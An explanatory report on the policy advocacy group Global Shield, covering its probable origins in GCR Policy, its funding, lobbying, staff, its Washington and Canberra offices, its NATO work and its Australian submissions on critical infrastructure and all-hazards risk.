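# Global Shield: its founding, leadership and organizational history

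## How Global Shield was founded and first funded

Global Shield is a non-profit organization that presses governments to adopt policies against global catastrophic risk, meaning events that would seriously harm human civilization worldwide, such as a severe pandemic, a nuclear war or an AI disaster. It started in 2023 or early 2024, probably as the successor to a small project called GCR Policy, and focused at first on the United States and Australia. In its profile on the non-profit jobs site Idealist (*Global Shield*), the organization describes itself as the first international advocacy group on this subject. Most public information about its beginnings comes from Global Shield or its funders, and they left out several of the dates.

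Global catastrophic risk is a broad category, and its causes have little in common. The research institute RAND covered six of them in an assessment for the US government: artificial intelligence, asteroid and comet impacts, nuclear war, severe climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes, according to New Space Economy's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*. Specialists usually work on one of these at a time. Global Shield takes an all-hazards approach, which means preparing for every kind of catastrophe through shared plans, assessments and powers, instead of treating each threat separately. "Threat-agnostic", the term in Founders Pledge's *Global catastrophic risks*, means much the same. (Founders Pledge is a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, and it helped to pay for Global Shield's launch.)

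The case for the all-hazards approach is that different global catastrophes would cause many of the same problems. *All-Hazards Policy for Global Catastrophic Risk*, a paper published by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), begins its summary with the many similarities and links between the risks. A pandemic and a nuclear war would both break supply chains, overload hospitals and keep officials from working. A government that has planned how to distribute food, or who takes over if ministers die, is better prepared for either. But shared plans help mostly after something has gone wrong. Preventing a laboratory from releasing a virus, for example, still requires rules written for laboratories.

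Policy advocacy means pressing lawmakers and officials to adopt or carry out particular policies, rather than only researching them. One example is Global Shield Australia's *Submission to the Department of Home Affairs' Consultation on Horizon 2* (2025), which deals with Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act. In a serious incident, the Act gives the government "last resort" powers to demand information from the operators of critical infrastructure and give them binding orders. If the prime minister and defence minister agree, the government can also ask the country's signals intelligence agency to step in against a cyber attack. Global Shield Australia made the modest request that the government decide in advance when it would use these powers, tell industry, and rehearse, including for early action against fast-moving threats such as AI failures. This preparation would be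 useful whatever caused the incident.

Global Shield is unrelated to the Global Shield against Climate Risks, a scheme that arranges disaster finance and insurance for countries especially vulnerable to climate change. The G7 and the V20, a group of such countries, launched the scheme in 2022. Its partners also shorten its name to "Global Shield", as the Centre for Disaster Protection (2024) did when it announced that it would coordinate the scheme's technical advisers.

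### GCR Policy

The earliest trace of Global Shield is its newsletter. *Global Shield's Newsletter*, an entry in the Reletter directory, listed the newsletter as four years old in mid-2026, with 69 issues, which places its start in about 2022. The newsletter now carries Global Shield's name, but the entry's web address still has the name "GCR Policy's newsletter".

GCR Policy, or GCRpolicy, tried to supply governments with ideas. Its stated mission, which P2P Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risk Policy* reproduces, was to shape government policy on global catastrophic risks. It wanted major governments to have measures in place by 2030 to "understand, prevent, prepare for and respond to" them. Its best-documented product is Global Catastrophic Risk Policy's *Policy ideas database* (2022), a sorted collection of specific, feasible proposals from existential risk studies, the field that deals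 with threats to humanity's survival. Part of the database was public, but readers had to request the full version.

Other groups in the field also used the database to share policy ideas. The form *Submit an Idea to AIPolicyIdeas.com* let contributors to a separate collection of AI policy ideas choose whether a proposal would appear on GCR Policy's public site as well, or only in the restricted version, which GCR Policy opened to independent researchers on request.

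It is less clear how this project became Global Shield. Founders Pledge later wrote that Global Shield works with governments to "better understand, prevent, prepare for, and respond to global catastrophes". GCR Policy used the same four verbs in the same order. This overlap and the newsletter make it likely that some of the same people continued under a new name, though the newsletter could have changed hands without its staff. Reletter credits the newsletter only to Global Shield, and the P2P Foundation names nobody at GCR Policy. Neither gives a date for the change of name.

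### The launch grant

Global Shield's first recorded funding is a $550,000 grant from six Founders Pledge members and the charity's Global Catastrophic Risks Fund (the GCR Fund). According to Founders Pledge's *Reducing global risks*, they gave the money in response to "an urgent funding gap", so that the team could continue its work and launch the organization. A team was therefore already at work before the launch. Founders Pledge's appeal to donors, *Reduce Global Catastrophic Risks this Giving Season*, instead describes "a critical advocacy organization" that faced the gap and then received a grant to launch. The two accounts are consistent if the people from GCR Policy had been working towards a larger organization and had run short of money, but Founders Pledge doesn't confirm this. It doesn't name the team's earlier home or funders, or explain what caused the gap.

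2023 was the GCR Fund's first year. It pools donations and spends them on making worldwide catastrophes less likely, limiting the damage if one happens, and spotting new risks early. Rescuing a young advocacy group falls well within its remit, since Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Fund* lists seed funding for novel projects among the things the Fund provides, and filling funding gaps among the factors its managers weigh.

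Founders Pledge has not published how much of the $550,000 came from the Fund and how much from the six members. Its 2023 accounts report that the Fund granted $322,170 in total that year. If the whole $550,000 was paid in 2023, the members contributed at least $227,830, and probably a good deal more, because the Fund's total also included grants to other recipients. If part of the $550,000 was paid in 2024, that minimum doesn't hold.

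Founders Pledge puts its support for Global Shield at $550,000, partly from the Global Catastrophic Risks Fund. The donation platform Giving What We Can lists Global Shield among the Fund's grantees on its *Global Catastrophic Risks Fund* page and describes the grant as "seed funding to launch the organization". Founders Pledge uses the same phrase for a $3,000,000 grant of October 2023 in its list of advised grants, which its staff evaluated and outside philanthropists paid. The shared phrase doesn't show that Global Shield received the larger grant. Founders Pledge's review of 2023 also mentions an advised grant to help launch a different organization, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, which is a better match for the $3,000,000.

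### The date of the launch and the first legal home

Founders Pledge counted the launch of Global Shield among the Fund's results for 2023. Its review of those results refers to the official announcement of the biosecurity initiative in February 2024, so it was finished in that month or later. "Helped launch" may therefore mean a grant made in 2023 to an organization that went public some months afterwards.

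US lobbying records show that Global Shield was lobbying in Washington by the spring of 2024 at the latest, which slightly narrows the range for its launch to between 2023 and then. Firms and organizations that lobby Congress must register and then report every quarter. In June 2024, ProPublica's *Lobbying by Social and Environmental Entrepreneurs, Inc. (formerly known as Global Shield)* contained three registrations and one first-quarter report, on emergency planning and the management of global catastrophic risk. The filings named four lobbyists, three of whom had held government posts, including a former chief of staff to a congressman and a former director at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA).

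Social and Environmental Entrepreneurs, the client named in that record, is a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that receives donations and does back-office work for projects without charitable status of their own. Global Shield seems to have begun as one of those projects. Despite the record's heading, the sponsor itself cannot once have been Global Shield, because it had already helped about 120 groups by February 2020, according to InfluenceWatch, a site openly hostile to its politics. More likely, someone first entered the client under the project's name and later replaced it with the sponsor's.

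A second early grant took the same route. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who funds a good deal of work on catastrophic risk, was the funder of $424,000 in general support, which a grantee can spend as it sees fit, in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 round. Longterm Wiki's *General support of Global Shield* lists Social and Environmental Entrepreneurs as the charity that would receive the money. The figure may be a recommendation rather than a payment, because the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* warned that Tallinn might not complete some of the grants if they proved too difficult or slow to arrange.

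### The Open Philanthropy grants

The largest sum came from Open Philanthropy, a big US grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving. Good Ventures, a foundation that finances many of Open Philanthropy's grants, published an earlier version of the grant announcement, which lists a single grant of $2,170,000 over two years. Open Philanthropy's later version lists two grants totaling $2,320,000 over two years. The difference suggests a second grant of $150,000, though Open Philanthropy does not break down the total. Longterm Wiki, which collects grant data from many funders, lists the money as one item dated February 2025, so the date of the smaller grant is unknown.

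Spread evenly, these grants come to $1,160,000 a year, about twice the $550,000 launch grant. Together with the launch grant and Tallinn's $424,000, they bring the known early funding to roughly $3.3 million. Open Philanthropy provided 70 percent of that total, so Global Shield depends heavily on Open Philanthropy renewing its support.

According to both versions of the announcement, Global Shield would focus first on the United States and Australia. Both also list the grants under two of Open Philanthropy's programme areas, potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence and biosecurity and pandemic preparedness. This is a slightly odd fit for an all-hazards group, since each programme deals with one family of threats. The grants were for advocacy of measures against global catastrophic risks in general, however, and nothing in the announcement limits Global Shield to AI and disease.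 The two programmes still give some idea of which hazards its main funder cared about most.

### The September 2024 summit

In September 2024, some months before the date given for the Open Philanthropy funding, Global Shield hosted a policy summit on global catastrophic risk. Members of Congress and representatives of FEMA, RAND and other organizations attended, according to Founders Pledge. They met to discuss how the government was carrying out the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act and what more Congress could do.

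That Act (6 U.S.C. § 821) requires the federal government to assess global catastrophic risk, with the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of FEMA coordinating the work. It originated in a June 2022 U.S. Senate bill, the *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022).

The summit therefore dealt with a law that officials were still putting into practice. This was a sensible place for an advocacy group to start, because Congress had already accepted the principle but it was unclear how thorough the assessment would be and whether anyone would act on it.

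The claims about what the summit achieved come from a funder, Founders Pledge. Its account of the year said only that RAND published its assessment after the summit, and that the assessment formed the basis for the Department of Homeland Security's own report to Congress. Its appeal to donors said that Global Shield had "driven Congressional action, leading to RAND's assessment". This claim is hard to accept as it stands, because RAND undertook the assessment in response to the 2022 Act, as New Space Economy notes, and the Act is older than Global Shield. The summit did not bring about the assessment, though it may have made Congress more attentive to the findings.

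Founders Pledge also says that Global Shield worked with Congress to require a new review of continuity of operations plans, which are meant to keep government offices running through a disaster. Founders Pledge considers the current plans outdated and calls good ones the first step towards resilience against all hazards. The claim about Global Shield's role is more believable than the one about RAND, because it concerns a specific request that a small lobbying group could get into a bill. But Founders Pledge does not name the bill or the legislators involved, or describe what Global Shield did to persuade them.

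## Who leads Global Shield and how its staff has grown

Global Shield's job advertisements list an executive director, a director of policy, a chief of staff and a director of brand and communications among its senior posts, but don't name the people who hold them. Jobe Solomon is its director of NATO policy, according to RUSI's *Jobe Solomon*, his biography on the website of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank. Global Shield's two largest funders, Founders Pledge and Open Philanthropy, announced their grants without naming the founders or anyone else who runs the organization. The staff has probably grown since the launch, but the evidence is mostly indirect and doesn't show when any leader arrived or left.

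### The posts in the job advertisements

*Global Growth and Development Manager*, a Global Shield job advertisement with a deadline of 18 May 2025, describes a post reporting to a director of policy in Australia. The manager would also plan fundraising with the chief of staff and prepare reports for the board, senior managers and funders. Global Shield therefore had a board and at least two senior posts by May 2025. It would accept applicants from anywhere in the world but preferred those in the Asia-Pacific region, and it wanted the manager's working day to overlap with eastern Australia's by four hours, so the work of expanding into new countries was run from Australia rather than Washington.

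The manager would compare countries, deal with lawyers and registrations, negotiate with partner organizations, look for donors and devise measures of Global Shield's impact, work that a large organization would split among several people. Global Shield also wanted someone comfortable with ambiguity who could build "processes from scratch", which suggests that it was still small. According to the copy of Global Shield's *Global Growth and Development Manager* on Effective Altruism New Zealand's website, the pay would roughly match that of a skilled professional with five to ten years' experience in the manager's own country. Global Shield was therefore looking for someone in mid-career rather than another director.

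Global Shield didn't explain whether its board governed the organization or only advised it. Global Shield seems to have begun as a project of a fiscal sponsor, and a sponsor's own board is legally responsible for its projects. If Global Shield had a governing board by May 2025, it had probably become a separate legal entity by then, but it could have had an advisory board while still a sponsored project.

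Global Shield's *US Policy Manager*, a job advertisement with a deadline of 1 February 2026 and a salary of $110,000 to $140,000, mentions an executive director. The manager would carry out advocacy in Washington under the executive director's "strategic direction" and help to represent Global Shield in meetings with senior officials. Global Shield mentioned no head of the US office between the two, so the executive director probably led the American work personally. The executive director's post may be much older than the advertisement. In 2025 Global Shield referred only to its "leadership" and "management", which could easily have included an executive director.

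The policy manager's duties in the same advertisement include helping the director of brand and communications work with journalists. Having a communications director often means an advocacy group has outgrown its first few employees. But the policy manager was also expected to draft press releases and opinion pieces and advise on the US office's budget, so the director may have had few staff or none.

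Global Shield's undated advertisement *Operations Associate*, on the job site TieTalent, was for a more junior employee who would report to the chief of staff. (The site lists the job in Washington, Utah, presumably in error for Washington, D.C.) Global Shield called itself "fast-growing" and listed its offices in this advertisement and the one from early 2026, but not in the one from May 2025, so the operations advertisement probably dates from closer to early 2026. Global Shield preferred applicants around Washington, D.C., or around Denver and Boulder, Colorado, where it listed no office. The team worked largely from home, so perhaps the chief of staff or another colleague lived in that part of Colorado.

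| Date | Evidence | Posts already in the structure | Post on offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 May 2025 (deadline) | Advertisement by Global Shield | Director of policy, chief of staff; also a board | Global growth and development manager |
| 1 February 2026 (deadline) | Advertisement by Global Shield | Executive director, director of brand and communications | US policy manager |
| Undated | Advertisement by Global Shield | Chief of staff | Operations associate |
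| Undated | Biography from RUSI | Director of NATO policy (Jobe Solomon) | None |

A job advertisement doesn't prove that Global Shield hired anyone or that its staff grew. An employer may withdraw the job, fail to fill it, or be replacing someone who has just left. The operations advertisement has closed, but it would have closed whether or not anyone got the job. Advertisements are better evidence for the other posts they mention, such as the new employee's supervisor, because Global Shield had no reason to tell applicants about posts that didn't exist. Even these posts can be vacant for a time, though, and in a small organization one person may hold two of them.

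### Jobe Solomon

Solomon came to Global Shield from the American defence department. According to RUSI, he has more than 20 years' experience in transatlantic security, defence policy and crisis response. He held senior roles in the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, which handles defence strategy and relations with foreign militaries. He oversaw security cooperation programmes there worth billions of dollars and led the response to major crises.

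He also led a team in the Pentagon's Europe and NATO office that dealt with the alliance's eastern flank. The team worked with allied governments to support Ukraine and to build resilience under Article 3 of the NATO treaty, which obliges members to maintain their capacity to resist attack. At Global Shield he presses governments on Article 3, so he already knows the subject and probably many of the officials. That knowledge is a considerable advantage for a small group, since an outsider can take years to learn who in a defence ministry is responsible for civil preparedness.

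His earlier work is closer to the all-hazards approach. He worked on stabilization, disaster preparedness and humanitarian relief in Afghanistan, Southeast Asia and elsewhere. He has a bachelor's degree in international relations from the University of California, Davis, and a master's in international conflict analysis from the University of Kent. RUSI lists him as a guest contributor but doesn't say when he moved to Global Shield or whether he manages anyone, so "director" may refer to his seniority rather than to running a department.

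### Jared Brown and Rumtin Sepasspour

Jared Brown may be Global Shield's executive director, and Rumtin Sepasspour may be its director of policy. Their careers fit these roles well, but the biographies describing them don't mention Global Shield, so both roles are unconfirmed.

Brown was an analyst of emergency management and homeland security at the Congressional Research Service, which does research for members of Congress. He had also been a policy analyst at the US Department of Transportation. He then became special advisor for government affairs at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. Seth Baum, the institute's executive director, announced the appointment in *GCRI Welcomes Special Advisor Jared Brown*. Brown held a similar post at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that focuses on the dangers of powerful technologies, especially AI.

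Jared Brown's task at GCRI was to help people who study catastrophic risk reach policymakers, especially in the US government. GCRI valued his "practical knowledge of the workings of the US government", according to the newsletter archive that contains GCRI's *May Newsletter*. He later became the Future of Life Institute's director of US and international policy and president of the Action Fund on Emerging Technology and Risk. That work included direct advocacy and formal advice on draft policies, according to *Jared Brown*, a profile by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. He had joined CNAS's task force on AI and national security.

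Brown's experience would be very useful for Global Shield's work in Washington. He used to analyse for Congress the emergencies that FEMA deals with, and FEMA has a leading role in the government's risk assessment. He also spent part of his career answering questions from congressional staff, so he would know what they need from an outside group.

Sepasspour worked for the Australian government as a policy officer in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet and as an intelligence analyst in the Department of Defence, according to *Rumtin Sepasspour*, a profile by Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. As a research affiliate at the centre, he led a project to strengthen the community of researchers who study existential and global catastrophic risk. He also sat on the board of the Commission for the Human Future, an Australian group.

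The Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the project, and its 2024 round later included Jaan Tallinn's grant to Global Shield. Sharing a funder is only a weak connection, because a few donors pay for much of the work in this field.

He advised on foreign policy and national security at the prime minister's department, according to *15 minutes in Canberra*, the Perth USAsia Centre's podcast on careers in foreign policy. In his episode, he explained how he presents catastrophic risks to a government audience. That is a large part of a policy director's job at an advocacy group, since research on human extinction rarely comes in a form that officials can act on. The department also publishes Australia's crisis management framework, which Global Shield Australia cited in its 2025 submission on cyber security.

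The case for Sepasspour is slightly stronger, because the director of policy worked in Australia and few Australians specialize in this subject. But other people could also fit these posts.

### The Washington lobbyists

The four lobbyists in the 2024 filings were Andy Keiser, Natalie Enclade, Nicholas Sadoski and Phil Anderson, according to ProPublica. Lobbyists must disclose certain government jobs, and every entry except Anderson's lists at least one. Keiser had been chief of staff to Mike Rogers, a congressman from Michigan. Sadoski had handled external affairs for the Pentagon office responsible for special operations and had handled congressional and public affairs at the State Department.

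Enclade's experience was the most relevant to catastrophic risk. She had been FEMA's director of individual and community preparedness. She had also worked for the Senate's homeland security committee, on loan from the Department of Homeland Security's Office of Inspector General.

These four people may not have been employees. Under US rules, an organization with in-house lobbyists files one registration for itself, while an outside firm files one for each client. The record contains three registrations, so Global Shield probably used at least one outside firm. ProPublica also warns that people named in filings may have stopped working for the client. The lobbyists show that Global Shield could pay for experienced help early on, but they don't add to its headcount.

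### Headcount

Global Shield probably had between five and ten employees in early 2026, an estimate based on job titles and grants. Its job advertisements and Solomon's biography mention five senior posts, and it advertised three more below them. If it filled each of the eight with a different person, it had at least eight employees, though Solomon may have arrived later.

The budget suggests a similar number of staff. At the salary range for the US policy manager, plus a quarter for taxes and benefits, each employee would cost about $137,500 to $175,000 a year. The Open Philanthropy grants, at $1,160,000 a year, would pay for six to eight people, with nothing left for travel, offices or outside lobbyists. Lower salaries or money from other donors would allow for more people.

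Some of these people must work for the Australian branch. Global Shield Australia's *Submission to the Department of Home Affairs' Consultation on Proposed Amendments* (2026) describes the branch as a member of the department's Resilience Expert Advisory Group and lists its contributions to an independent review and other recent consultations. The submission is technical, comparing two sections of the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act and proposing a change to one so that ministers could give companies orders about dangers such as space weather or a faulty software update. It shows a close knowledge of the Act, but the only contact it gives is a shared email address. The director of policy could have done all this work alone, but the post has other duties, so a colleague probably helped.

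Official filings are the best source for an exact staff count and the names of board members. American charities generally file a yearly tax return, the full version of which, Form 990, lists directors, senior officers and the number of employees. Australia's charity register usually names the people legally responsible for each charity. The American return may be of little help for Global Shield's first months, because a fiscal sponsor files one return for itself and all its projects, so Global Shield's first employees would be included in the sponsor's total.

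## Where Global Shield works and how it states its mission

Global Shield has offices in Washington, D.C., and Canberra, and probably nowhere else. It has had plans to open more since at least the spring of 2025. It now also lobbies NATO. It has reworded its description of itself several times, but in every version its purpose is to reduce global catastrophic risk of all kinds.

### The two offices and the plan for more

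The early grants paid for work in the United States and Australia, which Global Shield still called its "current locations" in May 2025. In its advertisement for a US policy manager, which closed on 1 February 2026, Global Shield listed offices in Washington and Canberra and said it planned to expand "in the coming years". These offices may be small, since the team did much of its daily work at home, but Global Shield expected the people who lobbied in the two capitals to spend a good deal of time there.

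In May 2025, Global Shield sought a growth manager to run its expansion. The manager would first write criteria for comparing countries, then judge where the law, politics and practicalities favoured a new office. The manager would next meet local charities, think tanks, experts and funders, and negotiate partnerships with some of them. Local lawyers would help set up and register a legal entity, which matters because countries differ in how far they let charities and foreign-funded groups try to influence politics. The manager would also seek donors for the new office and help its staff get started.

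A "Country Launch Kit", or handbook, would mean that each new office did not have to work all this out again. The manager was supposed to develop it, so it had not been finished in May 2025. Global Shield named no candidate countries in the advertisement. It preferred applicants from the Asia-Pacific region, which could reflect either where it hoped to expand next or the fact that the manager's supervisor worked in Australia.

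Nine months later Global Shield still listed only two offices, and there is no sign of a third since then.

### Global Shield Australia

The Australian office probably took shape in the first half of 2025. That January, Global Shield advertised for a Director of Global Shield Australia, to start around March or April on a salary of AU$140,000 to AU$180,000 plus pension contributions. The director would report to the executive director, a post that therefore existed at least a year before the US advertisement mentioned it. By 29 August 2025, the office was writing to the government under its own name. Some Australian work may have started earlier, since the first grants covered the country.

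Global Shield has not made clear who got the job. Two later copies of the advertisement could mean that the post fell vacant again. Global Shield's *Strategic policy leader for australia* appeared on the job site Jobstralia on 14 September, probably in 2025, under a different poster's name. Jobstralia's *Director, Australia Office* repeats parts of the January text word for word. These copies are weak evidence of a second search because job sites often recycle old advertisements.

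The office's legal form is also unknown. Most of its submissions call it an "independent" non-profit, which could mean independent of government and industry rather than of Global Shield, whose executive director was to supervise the office's director. The office's director was also to "help establish and/or maintain" Global Shield's legal obligations, wording that fits either a registered Australian charity or a branch that had not yet registered.

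The director was to draw up a national strategy, meet officials, manage the budget, speak to the press and find Australian donors. The office's publicly visible work is mostly written advice to the Department of Home Affairs on the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act. The office sent the department at least five submissions between August 2025 and May 2026.

In the first, besides its requests about the "last resort" powers, Global Shield Australia asked the government to include worst-case scenarios in its annual review of risks to infrastructure. It also wanted support for an Australian industry that could certify AI systems as safe, so the country would not have to rely on foreign regulators.

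Global Shield Australia's *Submission to the Consultation on the Independent Review* (2025), sent that December, was more ambitious, with eight recommendations and a draft clause for the Act. The clause would require the head of the department to assess all serious hazards to critical infrastructure at least every three years. The minister would then have to put the assessment, or a declassified version, before Parliament within 15 sitting days. The submission cited two foreign precedents, Britain's National Risk Register, which compares 89 risks by likelihood and impact, and the US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, the subject of Global Shield's 2024 summit.

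Global Shield Australia also wanted the Act to cover the data centres that train and run the most capable AI models. The Act applies to a data centre only if it works wholly or mainly for government or other critical infrastructure and handles "business critical data" for them. The Act could therefore exclude a centre in Sydney that trains a model hospitals and electricity grids later depend on.

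The department was meanwhile drafting stricter risk management rules for some kinds of infrastructure. Global Shield Australia asked the department, in its *Submission to the Department of Home Affairs' Consultation on Proposed Enhancements* (2026), to apply the rules to data centres, or at least to those that train or host advanced AI. The department left data centres out of its draft. Global Shield Australia repeated the request on 1 May in its *Submission to the Department of Home Affairs' Consultation on the Exposure Draft* (2026), although it recognized that the department was not considering the change in that round. The office also pointed out that companies might read one clause as an instruction to minimize their use of new technology, when the aim was to minimize the harm from it.

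A second submission of the same date dealt with the minister's power to give companies orders. Global Shield Australia had earlier asked for simpler procedures, clear guidance to industry and regular exercises. The department's proposed amendments would simplify the procedures, but the office was still asking for the guidance and exercises. Its earlier advice may have helped, though banks, water companies and cyber security groups had also asked for the government's emergency powers to be easier to understand and use. The office quoted their requests, some from 2020, in its December submission.

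Global Shield Australia has a seat on the department's Resilience Expert Advisory Group. The seat probably gives it some contact with officials between consultations, but doesn't show how often they take its advice.

### The work on NATO

Through its NATO post, Global Shield lobbies an alliance of 32 countries, most of which it could not afford to open an office in. According to RUSI, Jobe Solomon, Global Shield's director of NATO policy, wants to turn commitments under Article 3 into "enforceable standards and measurable outcomes". Article 3 requires members to be able to resist attack, which NATO now interprets as including protecting infrastructure and energy supplies, preparing civilians, and keeping government and essential services running.

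NATO members have made these promises more specific. At their 2022 Madrid summit, they agreed to define national resilience goals and plans and share them through a new committee, according to the European Centre of Excellence for Civilian Crisis Management's *NATO and Societal Resilience*. At The Hague in 2025, they promised to spend up to 1.5 percent of GDP by 2035 on infrastructure, civil preparedness and related purposes, as part of a 5 percent target for all defence spending.

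Solomon wrote in RUSI's *From Tehran to Brussels* that NATO has hardly explained what counts towards the 1.5 percent. Under an earlier spending target, some governments had included military pensions and border security. Sweden, which has given Ukraine more than $10.6 billion in military aid, was considering counting such aid as resilience spending, although the aid would do nothing to prepare Swedish hospitals or power stations for a crisis.

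Ahead of NATO's July 2026 summit in Ankara, Solomon proposed that the alliance publish rules on what qualifies, and that it and its members reserve part of their existing innovation funds for resilience projects. Solomon also proposed that NATO steer national spending towards its seven baseline requirements for resilience, much as it already sets targets for military capabilities.

None of this would be enforceable in the ordinary sense, because NATO decides by consensus and cannot fine a member that falls short. Published rules would work mainly by embarrassing members that don't meet them, so the "measurable" half of Solomon's aim is the more realistic one. He was writing in his own name, and Global Shield may ask governments for something slightly different in private.

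His proposals have much in common with the Australian work. Private companies own much of the infrastructure both aim to protect, including about 95 percent of the transatlantic undersea fibre-optic networks, by Solomon's figures. Both also call for published guidance for those companies. In Australia it would cover when the government would use its emergency powers, and at NATO it would cover which spending counts towards the 1.5 percent.

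### Changes in the mission statement

Global Shield's descriptions of itself differ in small ways.

| Date | Source | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Undated | Profile on Idealist | "world's first international advocacy organization" |
| January and May 2025 | Job advertisements by Global Shield | "international advocacy organization" |
| August and December 2025 | Submissions by Global Shield Australia | "all-hazards approach to preparedness" |
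| 1 February 2026 (deadline) | Job advertisement by Global Shield | "non-profit advocacy organization" |
| 13 February 2026 | Submission by Global Shield Australia | "non-profit policy advocacy organisation"; no mention of all hazards |
| 1 May 2026 | Two submissions by Global Shield Australia | "all-hazards approach to risk reduction" |

The change from "preparedness" to "risk reduction" is weak evidence of a turn towards preventing catastrophes, because Global Shield Australia was already talking about policies to "prevent and prepare for" risks in August 2025. Its wording also varies between documents written at the same time. In its two submissions to the department on 1 May 2026, it said it supported policies to "prevent and prepare for" catastrophic risk in one and to "reduce and prepare for" it in the other.

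The loss of "international" also means little, because Global Shield dropped the word in an advertisement that listed offices in two countries and promised more. In its job advertisements, it usually calls its approach "holistic", while the Australian office generally prefers "all-hazards". The Australian office probably chose that term to suit its audience, because Australia had widened some of its emergency powers in 2024 to cover all hazards and officials would know the term.

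GCR Policy, Global Shield's probable forerunner, set governments a target date of 2030. Global Shield's later statements contain no deadline, which makes its progress harder to judge.

### The claim to be first

Global Shield's claim to be the world's first international advocacy organization in this field probably dates from its early period. Founders Pledge made nearly the same claim in its account of 2024, calling Global Shield "first-of-its-kind". Global Shield left the claim out of its job advertisements in 2025, but that is weak evidence that it had withdrawn it.

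Other organizations were working on the whole range of global catastrophic risks before Global Shield. GCRI, for example, has annual reports going back to at least 2018. (It is also a project of Social and Environmental Entrepreneurs, the fiscal sponsor in Global Shield's lobbying record, but the sponsor has so many projects that this connection is weak.) Baum, in *Bio*, calls GCRI a "nonprofit think tank", and it mainly does research. But it also employed an adviser to bring that research to the US government, so it was doing some of the same work as Global Shield on a smaller scale.

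The Global Challenges Foundation had also called for an all-risks approach before Global Shield existed. In the foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2021*, executive director Jens Orback urged readers to review solutions "from a multi-risk perspective, not from a single issue silo". This was general advocacy rather than drafting a clause for a particular law.

Global Shield's claim to be the first is therefore plausible if "advocacy organization" means a group that mainly lobbies governments, and if the group must also cover every global catastrophic risk and work in more than one country. Under a looser definition of advocacy, the Global Challenges Foundation has a good case for having come first.

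### Whether to cover every risk at once

Global Shield Australia's main argument for covering all risks together is that only a national government can see how they combine. It wrote in December 2025 that the owner of a power station can plan for trouble at the station, but not for several industries failing at once. The office also found that the extra duties Australian law places on the country's most important infrastructure cover only cyber attacks, although losing a key supplier could interrupt the same services.

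Writing for RUSI, Solomon emphasized timing more. Europe's migration crisis, COVID-19, the war in Ukraine and the conflict with Iran each arrived before governments had recovered from the previous one. A country that prepares only for the last crisis may be weaker when a different one comes.

Some researchers have reached similar conclusions. Cremades (2026) summarized a survey of emerging or neglected contributors to global catastrophic risk. Five of the top 15 centred on AI and six on climate change, and nearly all depended on whether institutions could respond. Cremades concluded that governments that tackle threats one at a time will keep meeting new ones from the same causes. The survey ranks experts' concerns but doesn't test whether broad policies work better. Rhodes and Kemp (2024) also favour measures that address several risks together, but identifying such measures is the first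 of their five proposed steps, which suggests much of the work remains.

GiveWell, which researches where donations do most good, left open whether donors should support work on particular risks or on all of them together. The main drawback of covering every risk is that writing detailed rules requires detailed knowledge. Global Shield Australia's three recommendations in February 2026 all concerned AI, and making them required it to discuss stolen model weights (the files containing a trained AI system), opaque training data and human oversight. A small staff can hardly know as much about viruses, nuclear weapons and volcanoes as well. A group devoted to one subject could probably write better rules for it, but would have less reason to ask for a national assessment that might rank that subject low.

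Global Shield's broad approach also leads it to work on smaller emergencies. In December 2025 the Australian office defined catastrophic risk by whether an event would exceed Australia's ability to respond, a much lower threshold than harm to civilization worldwide. In May 2026 it wanted the minister's powers to cover criminals who attack computer systems for money. The justification is that a government would use the same powers in a far worse crisis, and officials are more likely to use them well if they have practised.
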